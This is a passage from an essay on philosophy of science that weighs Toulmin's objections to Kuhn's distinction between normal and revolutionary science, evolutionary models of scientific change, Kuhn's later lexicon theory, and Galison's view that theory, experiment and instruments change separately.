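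He drew the same lesson from politics. Historians once wrote that "there was a revolution" and felt no need to explain further. Later they found that even the French and American revolutions had left much in place, including most of the French rules of inheritance and the American legal system. Historians still call such events revolutions, but they look elsewhere for the explanation.

Toulmin argued against a complete breakdown of communication by pointing to the many physicists whose careers ran from 1890 to 1930, through the change from Newton to Einstein. If Kuhn was right, they should have described a conversion, or said that Einstein was very persuasive or that their jobs had depended on agreeing with him. Instead, many of them could give reasons for accepting relativity. Toulmin named none of these physicists, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that moved them.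 The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz is a better example, because he understood relativity without sharing its picture of the world. He explained the theory clearly in his lectures but continued to prefer the ether, partly because it let him keep space and time separate.

### Tidal waves and erosion

In the reply that Lakatos and Musgrave printed, Kuhn denied that he had retreated. He pointed out that Toulmin had put Kuhn's writings in the wrong order, and that the 1962 book had already counted discoveries such as X-rays as revolutions. He added that he had always regarded communication across a revolution as partial, though his book had named this problem without analysing it.

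Toulmin was therefore wrong about how Kuhn's views had developed, but correcting him does not justify the distinction between normal and revolutionary science. If Kuhn had always allowed revolutions to be small and partial, he had always needed a criterion other than completeness to tell them apart from normal science. He accepted that this "fundamental challenge" remained.

Kuhn's better reply was that Toulmin had described only half of the debate in geology, the half about whether catastrophes had natural causes. Geologists had also disagreed about whether sudden, destructive events had done much to shape the earth, and the uniformitarians lost that argument. Geologists came to accept two kinds of change, one slow and uniform and the other sudden and catastrophic, both with natural causes. "Even today we do not treat tidal waves as special cases of erosion," Kuhn wrote. He thought science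 also has two kinds of change.

Kuhn was right that two things can differ in kind even if both have natural explanations. Toulmin also exaggerated Cuvier's position by saying that Cuvier thought catastrophes were supernatural. Cuvier, who called them "revolutions", argued that no cause now at work was powerful enough to produce them, but this does not imply miracles.

But Kuhn's example made his case look easier than it is. A tidal wave of the kind he meant usually starts with a sudden movement of the sea floor, whereas erosion is slow wear by water, wind and ice. With Darwin's earthquakes, by contrast, slipping faults produce both tremors that nobody feels and earthquakes that destroy cities, and no natural boundary separates the two. For every earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, there are roughly ten of magnitude 6 or more and a hundred of magnitude 5 or more.

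To show that scientific change resembles Kuhn's example more than Darwin's, he would have needed evidence that normal research and revolutions have different causes. He instead argued that they affect existing beliefs differently. His own history of Bohr's atom suggests that the causes can be the same, since Bohr began with an ordinary puzzle.

### Toulmin's alternative

Toulmin proposed treating small conceptual changes, which he called micro-revolutions, as units of variation. At any time, scientists suggest many variants of the accepted theories, and only a small fraction survive and are passed on to the next generation. On this view, a micro-revolution is a proposal that may fail, and historians should ask separately why scientists proposed it and why they accepted it.

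Toulmin ended a 1961 book with a chapter on the evolution of scientific ideas, although the reviewer in The Spectator's *Relative Absolutes* thought people were pursuing the evolutionary analogy far too enthusiastically. He developed it over more than 500 pages in *Human Understanding* (1972), where he treats a science as a population of concepts, much as biologists treat a species as a population of varying organisms. Scientists can replace every concept over time without the science ending, because they do not replace them all at once. They judge a new concept by whether it helps close the gap between what they can explain and what they would like to explain. The two further volumes Toulmin promised never appeared, according to *Dear Prudence* in the London Review of Books.

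Toulmin's 1965 paper separates three aspects of scientific change:

- The amount of new work depends largely on conditions outside the science, such as how many people have the chance to do original research.
- The direction of new work depends on a mixture of internal and external influences, since scientists often take hypotheses from analogies with distant subjects.
- The selection of new ideas depends mostly on the profession's own standards, though Toulmin thought that complete independence from outside influence might be impossible.

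These distinctions are useful because Kuhn's idea of a crisis combines the three aspects. In the quantum crisis after 1922, physicists produced more new theories, tried more radical ones and soon accepted one of them. But scientists in another field could propose many radical theories and reject them all, so a crisis could occur without a revolution. There could also be a revolution without a crisis if scientists accepted the only radical theory proposed in decades, as Watkins thought happened when Newton's theory replaced Kepler's.

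Toulmin also used selection to explain how scientists can argue reasonably about fundamentals. In his view, the two sides need not share principles or axioms, because they share procedures for choosing between theories. These procedures change too, but more slowly than the theories do.

This leaves room for a difference in kind, because choosing a new theory by existing standards is different from changing the standards, and Kuhn had said that revolutions change them. Standards can also change quickly. Within a few years of 1925, most physicists had accepted quantum mechanics, a fundamental theory that predicts only probabilities, though Einstein never accepted it as a complete account of nature.

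### Is scientific variation blind?

Scientists invent hypotheses to solve particular problems, whereas in Darwin's theory a mutation does not become more likely because it would help the organism. L. J. Cohen raised this difference against Toulmin in *Is the Progress of Science Evolutionary?* (1973), and Paul Thagard used it in 1980 to argue against evolutionary theories of knowledge in general. In *Where Guesses Come From* (1989), Stein and Lipton observe that if scientists guessed at random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually produce hypotheses about asteroids rather than steroids.

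Toulmin had accepted in *Human Understanding* that variation and selection are often linked in science, because people who propose ideas know how their colleagues will judge those ideas. His model can therefore survive the objection, but it explains less than Darwin's. Darwin could explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings without assuming that anything had aimed at the result. If scientists aim at good theories and often come close on the first try, selection explains only part of their success.

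Stein and Lipton try to restore the analogy with evolution by arguing that whatever guides scientists' guesses came from earlier trial and error. They compare this to the evolution of the wing, which needs too many mutations to appear all at once. A half-wing might have survived because it helped its owner trap insects, and later mutations could build on it. Similarly, a chemist puzzled by a compound starts from explanations that worked for similar compounds. Kuhn's exemplars also guide research in this way.

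They add that guesses look better guided than they are because people forget the failures. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a swindler writes to 64 gamblers. He tells half that a team will win its next match and the other half that it will lose, then does the same for each later match with only those who received the correct forecast. After six matches, one gambler has received six correct forecasts from someone who knew nothing about the sport. A scientist who remembers only the guess that worked may similarly overestimate how well she was guided.

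This is a plausible account of some discoveries, but it is hard to test. If nobody recorded how scientists arrived at a useful rule of thumb, one can always suppose it began as a lucky guess.

The account also bears on Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. Since exemplars guide normal research, Stein and Lipton conclude that scientists who set them aside in a crisis must search for new ones largely without guidance. An evolutionary model could then keep Kuhn's distinction as a difference in how much guidance scientists have. But this would be a difference of degree, and it does not fit every revolution. When Einstein looked for a new theory of gravity, he required its equations to reduce to Newton's where gravity is weak. Stein and Lipton count such requirements among the rules that guide large changes of theory.

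The biologists Levins and Lewontin raise a more basic doubt in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*. A population can change because its individuals change or, even if they don't, because some types persist and others disappear. They know of no historical process except the evolution of living things that works in the second way. Toulmin's physicists changed their minds, which seems to be a case of individuals changing. Toulmin could answer that the concepts are what vary, and that a physicist who gives up Newton's concepts for Einstein's is selecting among them. This answer works only if a concept stays much the same as it passes from one scientist to another, and Kuhn denied that words such as "mass" keep their meaning in a revolution.

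### Who decides which ideas survive?

Lakatos attacked *Human Understanding* on different grounds. In *Understanding Toulmin* (1978), he compared reading Toulmin to wandering through a maze with no centre. He then asked how Toulmin would tell good scientific theories from bad ones, which Lakatos considered the central problem of the philosophy of science.

Lakatos wanted explicit rules that an outsider could apply. Forrai, in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, explains that he classed Toulmin, Kuhn and Michael Polanyi as elitists, who think that experienced scientists can recognise a good theory but cannot say by what rules. Lakatos made three objections, and Forrai suggests how an elitist might answer each:

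| Lakatos's objection | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can pick out the experts without already knowing which opinions are good | People trust parents and teachers without rules, and these direct them to other authorities |
| Every change of opinion among the experts would count as progress | The experts may later decide that a change was a mistake |
| The experts are no help when they disagree | One can suspend judgement until they agree |

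The answer to the last objection is good enough for outsiders, but scientists in a divided field have to choose a theory to work on now. During a revolution, they often disagree about the standards they are supposed to use to select theories. Toulmin's model is then little help in choosing a side, though historians can use it later to describe who won.

The philosopher David Hull made a more detailed case for selection in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988). He thought it was a mistake to copy the details of genetics, and looked for a definition of selection that would also cover the immune system. The immune system is a counterexample to Levins and Lewontin's view if an immune response counts as a historical process. Hull defined selection in terms of replicators and interactors. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through a series of copies. An interactor interacts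 as a whole with its surroundings, in a way that causes some replicators to spread more than others. Selection occurs when the success or failure of interactors determines which replicators persist. In biology, genes are typical replicators and organisms are typical interactors. In science, ideas are the replicators and scientists are the interactors, who affect which ideas spread by testing, using and publicising them.

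Hull argues that this process works because scientists want others to use their ideas and credit them as the source. To win support they must cite earlier work, which makes their own look less original. They seldom test results that help them, but they do test results that threaten their views, so the most severe tests usually come from opponents. Scientists also punish fabricating results more severely than stealing ideas, because theft hurts one person while a false result hurts everyone who relies on it. An official of the US National Institutes of Health reported 50 detected cases of serious fraud in 20,000 projects over five years, or 0.25 per cent. This figure excludes undetected fraud, so the true rate may be higher.

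Hull's account gives Lakatos a reason to trust scientists' collective judgement, since scientists are harmed by their own mistakes and their rivals have an interest in finding them. It does not provide the rules Lakatos wanted.

Hull also expects science to change fastest when scientists divide into competing groups. Most groups have little noticeable effect, but occasionally a small one succeeds and its ideas spread through the whole field, so this kind of change could be very uneven.

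### One mechanism can produce steps of very different sizes

According to *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection*, Darwin thought that natural selection works by small steps and admitted that his theory would fail if it did not. Hull, however, sees nothing in the evolutionary process that requires it to be gradual. If Hull is right, Toulmin could show that all scientific change comes from variation and selection without showing that it is gradual.

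Suppose, for example, that every innovation starts by altering one concept and has an even chance of stopping there. If it does not stop, scientists have to revise further concepts, and after each round there is again an even chance that they have finished. In one field, each further round adds one concept to the total. In another, where concepts depend more closely on one another, each further round doubles the total.

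| Further rounds | Share of innovations | Concepts altered if each round adds one | Concepts altered if each round doubles the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 64 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,024 | 11 or more | 1,024 or more |

In both fields, three-quarters of innovations alter only one or two concepts, so someone who saw only a handful might not notice any difference between the fields. But in the field where the total doubles, about one innovation in a thousand alters more than a thousand concepts. These upheavals have no special cause, since they begin in the same way as every other innovation and stop by the same rule. We therefore can't infer that this field changes gradually just because a single mechanism produces all its innovations.

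The example also shows why Kuhn needed evidence beyond the size and rarity of revolutions to defend a difference in kind. The field with doubling has innovations that alter 32, 64 or 128 concepts, so any line between small and large would be arbitrary. A historian of that field might still easily conclude that there were two kinds of change, because the record would show long quiet periods and an occasional upheaval. Only measurement could show whether a real science resembles either field.

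An evolutionary model fits both fields equally well. *Does Science Evolve?*, a review of Chris Haufe's *How Knowledge Grows* (2022), argues more generally that one can describe any cultural change over time in evolutionary terms, so such a description is useful only if it teaches something about the case. Toulmin's model is useful when it separates the amount, direction and selection of new ideas, but it cannot show how large the steps in scientific change are.

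Biologists have had a similar argument about the speed of evolution. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that most species change little for most of their existence, and that new species usually form in small, isolated populations and do so quickly by geological standards. If a species takes 50,000 years to form and then lasts for 5 million, the change takes up about 1 per cent of its history, and the rocks may preserve no intermediate forms. But an animal that breeds once a year would go through 50,000 generations in that time, so each step could be tiny.

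Whether such a change counts as gradual therefore depends on the unit of time. The same is true of the quantum crisis. It lasted about three years, which is very short in the history of physics but long enough for physicists to publish many papers, each revising the ones before it.

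## Did Kuhn give up the sharp divide?

Toulmin charged Kuhn with retreating from the sharp divide. Kuhn replied, in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited, that *Structure* had already included small revolutions. Kuhn (1962) had written that a revolution need seem revolutionary only to people whose own paradigm it affects, and his examples included the discoveries of X-rays and Uranus.

Kuhn's example of Uranus shows how small a revolution could be. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded the planet as a star at least seventeen times. One of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. When William Herschel noticed the motion in 1781, he announced a comet, and months passed before anyone suggested that its orbit was planetary. Kuhn thought that this small change in what astronomers expected to see helped them discover more than a dozen asteroids between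 1801 and 1850.

Although Kuhn had not changed his mind about the size of revolutions, he did weaken his claim about crises. In 1962 he had written that a revolution requires a sense that something has gone wrong. In the 1969 postscript, he wrote that crises usually precede revolutions but don't have to. He added that a crisis may start outside the field that experiences it, for example when a specialty has to absorb a new instrument such as the electron microscope. He had also conceded that the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this allows several paradigms to compete for a long time, which is hard to reconcile with separate periods of normal and revolutionary science.

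These concessions preserved the distinction in kind between normal and revolutionary science but made it harder to apply. If a revolution can be small and can happen without a crisis, a historian needs some other way to recognise one.

### Kuhn's paired cases

In his reply to the London critics, Kuhn tried to show by example that one can tell normal from revolutionary change. He began with the hydrogen spectrum, calling Niels Bohr's theory of it revolutionary but not Arnold Sommerfeld's theory of its fine structure.

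Bohr proposed in 1913 that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies:

Eₙ = −13.6 eV/n²

Here n is a whole number and eV is a unit of energy. The electron gives off light only when it drops from one level to another, and the frequency of the light need not match the frequency at which the electron circles. Electrodynamics required the two to match, so physicists had to give up an accepted principle inside the atom. A few years later, Sommerfeld kept Bohr's levels and jumps but allowed for elliptical orbits and relativity, which split the levels slightly. The second level, for example, becomes two levels whose energies differ by about one part in 75,000. This splitting explained why some spectral lines are groups of very close lines.

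Kuhn admitted that this pair was too extreme to be fully informative, because the two theories differ in too many ways and Bohr's affected so many people. He therefore added closer pairs, beginning with electricity. André-Marie Ampère separated the effects of electric currents from those of static charge, which electricians had previously treated together. Georg Ohm's law then required them to reconnect concepts they had been applying separately to current and to charge. Kuhn classed both changes as revolutionary (Ampère's at least for French electricians), although the second partly reversed the first. But he counted the Joule–Lenz law as normal science, because physicists already had the concepts it relies on.

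Physicists had the concepts needed to state James Joule's law thanks to Ohm, who published in 1827, fourteen years before Joule. If Joule had found the same regularity in 1820, he would have had to redefine resistance to state it, and Kuhn might have called his law revolutionary. Whether a result is normal science therefore depends on which concepts the community already has, so nobody can tell from the law alone.

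Kuhn's last pair was oxygen and neon. Lavoisier's discovery of oxygen was revolutionary because it was inseparable from a new theory of combustion and acidity. Kuhn thought Carl Wilhelm Scheele's discovery of the same gas was perhaps not revolutionary, and Priestley's surely was not. The discovery of neon was normal science because helium had already given chemists the idea of an inert gas and a column for it in the periodic table. In 1897 William Ramsay predicted an undiscovered gas between helium (atomic weight 4) and argon (about 40). He and Morris Travers found neon (about 20) the following year.

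Kuhn left out a more awkward case, argon, the first inert gas that chemists isolated. When Lord Rayleigh and Ramsay announced it in 1894, the periodic table had no place for it and it did not combine with anything. Dmitri Mendeleev, who had devised the table, suggested that it might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule. Chemists eventually added a column without changing the others. They had to give up the assumption that every element forms compounds, but they did not replace a theory. Argon seems more revolutionary than neon and less so than oxygen, the kind of intermediate case that Toulmin's view predicts.

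### Revolutionary for whom?

Kuhn wrote that people repeatedly asked him whether some development was normal or revolutionary, and that he usually had to say he did not know. He thought he needed an answer for far more cases than he had supplied, though not for every case. To classify an episode, a historian must know what the scientific group was committed to before and after it, and often how the group first reacted. Kuhn thought historians had studied few episodes that closely.

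Kuhn also thought that whether a development was normal or revolutionary depended on whom it was for. Copernicus's astronomy was a revolution for everyone. The discovery of oxygen was a revolution for chemists, but for most mathematical astronomers oxygen was just another gas. Pierre-Simon Laplace was an exception because he also worked on heat and chemistry.

The rule is useful only if one can identify a group without already knowing its paradigm. *Structure* defined a paradigm as what the members of a community share, and a community as people who share a paradigm. Kuhn conceded in the postscript that this circularity caused real difficulties. He proposed identifying communities first, by finding out who attends the same conferences, who exchanges drafts and letters, and who cites whom. His example was the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Before the group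 became famous, nobody could have identified it from its members' degrees or professional societies.

Kuhn expected these methods to reveal communities of perhaps a hundred people, and occasionally far fewer. This fits his remark that a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people.

This answers some of Toulmin's doubts well, because a change can be tiny on the scale of science and still force one group to rebuild its commitments. But Kuhn also concluded that many episodes would be revolutionary for no community, many for a single small group, some for several groups, and a few for all of science, which suits Toulmin's view. So normal and revolutionary science could differ in kind within each community and in degree across science as a whole.

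Kuhn believed that asking whether a development was normal or revolutionary for a particular group would yield answers "as precise as my distinction requires". That requires groups to have clear boundaries, which networks of letters and citations often lack. Suppose a discovery upsets the forty people at the centre of a network but not the hundred others who cite them occasionally. The discovery is a revolution if the community consists of those forty, but if it includes all 140, most of its members have seen only an addition to knowledge.

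### Sorting the world into kinds

From the 1980s, Kuhn redefined the distinction in terms of how scientists classify things. In *What Are Scientific Revolutions?*, which he wrote in 1981 and published in 1987, his example of normal change was Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. Its discoverers already had both concepts and could measure both quantities. In revolutionary change, scientists make discoveries they cannot state with the concepts they had before.

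One of Kuhn's cases was Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800. Volta stacked pairs of silver and zinc discs and put wet card between the pairs. He thought that the contact between the two metals produced the electricity, so for him the basic unit was a pair of discs, and the card only connected one unit to the next. Later physicists divided the same stack differently, taking the unit to be two metals with the liquid between them. Kuhn concluded that in a revolution scientists change which things they group together, and that they have to make several such changes at once.

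In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) narrowed this to a claim about kind terms, words such as "dog", "planet" and "gold" that sort things into kinds. He called a community's structured vocabulary of such terms its lexicon. He also proposed a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. Every dog is a mammal, so "dog" and "mammal" may overlap, but nothing is both a dog and a cat.

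The word "planet" shows how two lexicons can conflict:

| Astronomy | Planets in both lists | Planets in this list only |
|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's | Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Sun, moon |
| Copernicus's | Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Earth |

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's lists of planets share five members, but neither list contains the other. An astronomer therefore cannot add Copernicus's kind "planet" to Ptolemy's lexicon and keep Ptolemy's kind too. Ptolemy's terms also cannot express Copernicus's claim that planets travel around the sun, because Ptolemy's planets include the sun and the claim would imply that it travels around itself.

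Incommensurability now meant this kind of untranslatability, and it affected only the areas where two lexicons differ. Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons. A French speaker must choose among *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and other words for floor coverings, so no French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. French speakers can still learn English, just as historians can learn Ptolemy's astronomy. Kuhn thought this made them bilingual rather than translators, and that they must remember which community they are talking to.

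As stated, the no-overlap principle is too strong. Acetic acid is both an acid and an organic compound, although many acids are not organic and many organic compounds are not acids. Kuhn later restricted the principle to terms that contrast with one another, so that "male" and "horse" may overlap but "horse" and "cow" may not. This repair is reasonable, but one must now know which terms contrast to tell whether a new kind breaks the rule.

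### An animal that did not fit

Kuhn mentioned the duck-billed platypus as a creature that would force people to redesign part of their classification. He did not work the example out, but its history shows what he meant. Naturalists in 1800 expected animals to combine features in certain ways:

| Animal | Covering | Feeds young on milk | How young are born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Fur or hair | Yes | Alive |
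| Bird | Feathers | No | From eggs |
| Platypus | Fur | Yes | From eggs |

George Shaw, who described the platypus in 1799, suspected that someone had stitched a duck's bill onto another animal. In the 1820s the anatomist Johann Meckel reported that the female has milk glands, and in 1884 William Caldwell confirmed that she lays eggs.

Naturalists could not add the platypus to their classification without changing it. Counting it as both a mammal and an egg-laying animal of some other class would have made two contrasting kinds overlap. The French zoologist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire wanted a separate class for it, but then fur and milk would no longer have been enough to make an animal a mammal. He avoided this problem by denying that its glands produced milk. Zoologists eventually kept the platypus among the mammals and stopped requiring mammals to bear live young. They had to divide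 the class into mammals that lay eggs, which include the echidnas, and mammals that do not.

A zoologist can name a new species of deer without changing any other kind. The contrast with the platypus is clear, and it does not depend on how important the discovery was. Some very minor changes therefore qualify as revolutions under this criterion. Zoologists had to change the meaning of "mammal" for a handful of species, and they took 85 years to establish the facts.

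The lexical criterion also changes the verdict on some of Kuhn's earlier examples:

| Episode | Kuhn's earlier verdict | Did scientists have to redraw existing kinds? |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's astronomy | Revolutionary | Yes: the earth became a planet, and the sun and moon ceased to be planets |
| Lavoisier's oxygen | Revolutionary | Yes: metals became simple substances, and their calxes became compounds |
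| Uranus | Revolutionary | No: one object moved from the stars to the planets |
| Neon | Normal | No: it joined an existing column |
| Ohm's law | Revolutionary | Unclear: current and resistance are quantities, and the no-overlap principle is about sorting things |

Kuhn had used the discovery of Uranus as one of his examples when rebutting Toulmin, but by his 1990 standard the discovery looks like normal science. So Kuhn did eventually move the boundary, though he did so to make it more precise.

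### Revolutions that add a branch

In the same address, Kuhn compared revolutions to speciation, in which one biological species splits into two. For many years he had thought they corresponded to mutations. He now noticed that after a revolution there are usually more scientific specialties than before. Sometimes a branch splits off from an older field, and sometimes a new field forms where two others seem to overlap, as physical chemistry and molecular biology did. People often welcome such a field as a reunification of the sciences, but it gradually acquires its own journals, professional society and university chairs, and seldom or never merges with either parent.

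Biologists define many species as groups whose members do not breed with outsiders. Kuhn thought a specialty's lexicon isolates it in a similar way, because it helps members communicate with one another and hinders full communication with everyone else. He regretted this isolation but thought more powerful tools probably required it. He suspected that an energetic campaign to unify knowledge might slow its growth.

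If a revolution can be a new branch, nothing has to disappear. This comparison fits molecular biology well, since the field gained the double helix without giving up an old exemplar. It fits Copernicus poorly, because no specialty of Ptolemaic astronomy survived beside Copernican astronomy.

In *Kuhn's Evolutionary Social Epistemology* (2011), the philosopher K. Brad Wray distinguishes revolutions, in which a community replaces its lexicon, from the creation of new specialties, in which some members leave and develop a lexicon of their own. One of his examples is virology. In the 1890s researchers found that some infectious agents pass through filters fine enough to stop bacteria, and many took them for very small bacteria. Virology became a separate science as its members developed a distinct concept of a virus, while bacteriologists went on studying bacteria. Wray's distinction is clearer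 than Kuhn's, but it means that Kuhn's comparison with speciation fits new specialties better than it fits revolutions.

Kuhn also said that revolutions present problems very similar to those biologists face with new species. Biologists have difficulty identifying a new species until some time after it has formed, and even then they cannot date its origin. In 1962 Kuhn had thought that participants rarely recognise a crisis explicitly, and by 1990 he thought that even historians could not say exactly when a revolution happened.

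### Does a change of lexicon differ in kind from other changes?

In *Reconstructing Scientific Revolutions* (1993), the German philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene interprets Kuhn as holding throughout that a revolution changes the relations of similarity and difference by which a community sorts the world. He thinks Kuhn's later writings on the lexicon express more exactly what Kuhn had described in *Structure* as a change of world. Wray thinks the later definition gives historians a workable test.

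There is a good argument that Kuhn kept the sharp divide. Toulmin had objected that only size separates revolutions from other changes, but whether two kinds overlap improperly doesn't depend on the size of the change. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's lists of planets would conflict even if they differed by only two bodies, one found only in Ptolemy's list and the other only in Copernicus's.

Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen make the opposing case, using tools from cognitive psychology to study scientific change. They represent a concept as a frame, a set of attributes that can each take several values. In the platypus table, the columns are attributes and the entries are values. A frame also records which values go together, such as feathers with eggs. Chen and Barker argued in *Continuity Through Revolutions* (2000) that scientists can change a frame piece by piece, without a crisis,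 until they have a new taxonomy. This contradicts Kuhn's earlier claim that the changes in a revolution must happen together.

One of the cases in the three philosophers' book, *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2006), is nuclear fission. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium, element 92, with neutrons and produced new radioactive substances. In the nuclear reactions known at the time, a nucleus gained or lost only small particles, so its atomic number changed by no more than one or two. Physicists therefore looked for products with atomic numbers close to uranium's, and believed they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea.

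In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann tried to separate what they took to be radium, element 88, from the barium they had used to collect it. They failed because the substance was itself barium, element 56. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. If one piece is barium, the other must be krypton, element 36, since the protons have to add up:

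92 = 56 + 36

In terms of frames, physicists accepted a new value for one attribute of a nuclear reaction, the size of the pieces it produces, and kept the other attributes and most of nuclear physics. They then had to reclassify most of the supposed elements beyond uranium as lighter ones, which chemists could do one substance at a time.

The fission case shows that scientists can reorganise part of their taxonomy and use the unchanged parts to judge the new kinds. It is weaker evidence that revolutions are slow, since physicists accepted fission within weeks. It also does not refute Wray, who can agree that the change came in pieces and still ask whether the final lexicon conflicts with the original one.

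Both sides can be right, because two lexicons may be incompatible even though every scientist between them made only a small adjustment. A case from biology shows how. Populations of the greenish warbler live in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. In the traditional account, neighbouring populations breed with each other all the way round, but the two forms that meet in Siberia mostly do not. Breeding and not breeding differ in kind, yet no single step around the ring takes a bird from one species to another. Later genetic work found that the ring had probably had gaps in the past, but the argument only requires that such a ring be possible.

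Kuhn's idea of the lexicon therefore restores a difference in kind between a science before and after some changes. It does not show that the researchers who brought about those changes were doing a different kind of work from their colleagues, which is what Kuhn had claimed in 1962 when he contrasted normal with extraordinary research.

### The book Kuhn did not finish

Kuhn worked on a book about these ideas for more than a decade and left it unfinished when he died in 1996. The University of Chicago Press published the surviving chapters in 2022 in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn*, edited by Bojana Mladenović. The volume also includes a paper he gave in Tokyo in 1986 and three lectures he gave in London in 1987.

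Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* (2022) divides Kuhn's work after *Structure* into two periods. Until the early 1980s he mostly clarified and defended the book, and from the mid-1980s he revised it more radically. This supports Kuhn against Toulmin about 1965, though he may have retreated twenty years later. Mladenović also reports that the late Kuhn distinguished between the questions scientists, historians and philosophers ask about science, and came to see scientific change as revolutionary "only when seen from a great historical distance".

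If she is right, Kuhn gave up more than his 1990 address suggests. In that address he still intended to distinguish developments that require local taxonomic change from those that do not. A scientist could in principle notice such a change at the time. But the two positions are compatible if the changes are usually small. A historian who goes straight from Ptolemy to Newton meets all of them at once, whereas astronomers had a century and a half after Copernicus to make them.

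Reviewers have stressed the ideas that Kuhn kept in his later work. Physics World's *Thomas Kuhn new insights into a revolutionary philosopher of science* emphasises his aim of recovering how past scientists reasoned, to show the merits and deficiencies that led people to adopt one lexicon rather than another. This is far from the picture of revolution as irrational conversion that Popper had attacked. Steven Shapin observed in the London Review of Books that Kuhn never gave up a provocative idea from *Structure*, that we should not think of scientific change as bringing scientists closer to the truth. The comparison with speciation suits that idea, since species branch without heading towards a goal.

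Kuhn planned nine chapters in three parts. He completed drafts of five and part of a sixth, and much of what he finished concerns how people, including young children, learn to recognise kinds. He left only notes for the last three chapters, which were to explain how science can be rational and progressive despite incommensurability. He also planned an appendix comparing the new book with *Structure* in detail, but never wrote it.

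## Do theories, experiments and instruments change at the same time?

In his last writings, Kuhn identified revolutions by changes in scientists' vocabulary. The historian of physics Peter Galison thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to language and theory and too little to laboratory work. He argued that theories, experiments and instruments each have their own history, so a revolution in one can leave the others largely unchanged. If he is right, the claim that all three change together is false, and some physicists may be doing normal science in the laboratory while their colleagues rebuild the theory.

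### Three pictures of scientific change

Galison (1988) drew three diagrams in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, all with time running from left to right. The diagram for the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s, shows observation and experiment as one unbroken strip, with a row of separate blocks on top, one for each theory. On this view, observations continue to accumulate when theories change. Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, hoped to build all scientific knowledge on simple reports of experience, such as where a pointer stood when someone saw a spark.

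Galison calls Kuhn, Feyerabend and other critics of the 1950s and 1960s antipositivists. They argued that what scientists observe depends on the theory they hold, so every break in theory is also a break in observation. One of their examples was the curved track of a particle in a magnetic field. An electron going up leaves the same curve as a positron, its positively charged counterpart, coming down, so a physicist who has never heard of positrons will see an electron.

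The example supports the antipositivists less than it seems to. In 1932 Carl Anderson put a lead plate across the path of such particles. A particle loses energy in the plate, so its track curves more tightly after it comes out. From this Anderson could work out which way the particle had been going, and therefore that its charge was positive, without any new theory of matter.

Each group could also tell the same history in its own way. The positivist Carl Hempel described the physics of the hydrogen atom as building up from facts, with Ångström measuring the spectral lines, Balmer finding a formula for them and Bohr explaining the formula. Lakatos thought that physics would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because theorists would soon have deduced his results. In Kuhn's account, which fits neither version, Bohr came upon Balmer's formula partway through his own work.

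Galison's own diagram shows theory, experiment and instruments as rows of blocks. Each row has breaks, but a break in one row usually falls beside the middle of a block in the next, so the three don't usually all change at once. He called the rows intercalated, or interleaved, and compared them to a brick wall, where staggered joints help keep the wall from splitting from top to bottom. No row is the foundation for the others, and historians have to find out where the breaks fall in each period.

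In a chapter of his book *Image and Logic* (1997), reprinted as *Trading Zone*, Galison gives a reason to expect breaks in theory, experiment and instruments to happen at different times. When a radically new theory appears, experimenters test it with their best-established instruments. This is sensible, because a surprising result from an untried instrument may come from a flaw in the instrument. But simultaneous breaks would be rare by chance alone, so their rarity does not prove that scientists avoid them. If each of the three broke independently once every 20 years on average, all three would break in the same year only about once in 8,000 years.

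Galison's cases do show that the layers can change separately. Kuhn knew of no clearer crisis than the one before quantum mechanics, yet experimenters kept measuring spectra, specific heats and the radiation of hot bodies through 1926 and 1927 much as before. In the 1980s, physicists discovered ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. Accepted theory had made such materials seem so unlikely that some researchers worked on them without telling their bosses, and theorists could at first say almost nothing about the discovery. In the same decade, other theorists turned to string theory with no clear prospect of testing it experimentally.

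### Pictures and counts

Galison's main evidence in *Image and Logic* is the history of the instruments that detect subatomic particles. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, a symposium on the book, Galison (1999) divides these instruments into two traditions.

The image tradition began with the cloud chamber of C. T. R. Wilson, a British physicist who also studied the weather and wanted to imitate clouds in the laboratory. When damp air expands suddenly, it cools, and water condenses on the charged atoms left by a passing particle, forming a visible trail of droplets. In a nuclear emulsion, a thick photographic layer, the particle leaves a line of dark grains instead. In a bubble chamber, it leaves a line of bubbles in a liquid that is about to boil. Physicists passed on the skills in person. Robert Millikan taught Anderson, who taught Donald Glaser, the inventor of the bubble chamber.

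The logic tradition began with electrical counters such as the Geiger–Müller counter, which gives a pulse when a particle passes through it. A single pulse says little about the particle's path, so physicists placed counters one above another and built circuits that registered only pulses arriving together. Two unrelated particles can still set off both counters by accident. If the counters fire r₁ and r₂ times a second, and the circuit treats pulses less than τ seconds apart as simultaneous, the number of accidental coincidences per second is about:

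R = 2τr₁r₂

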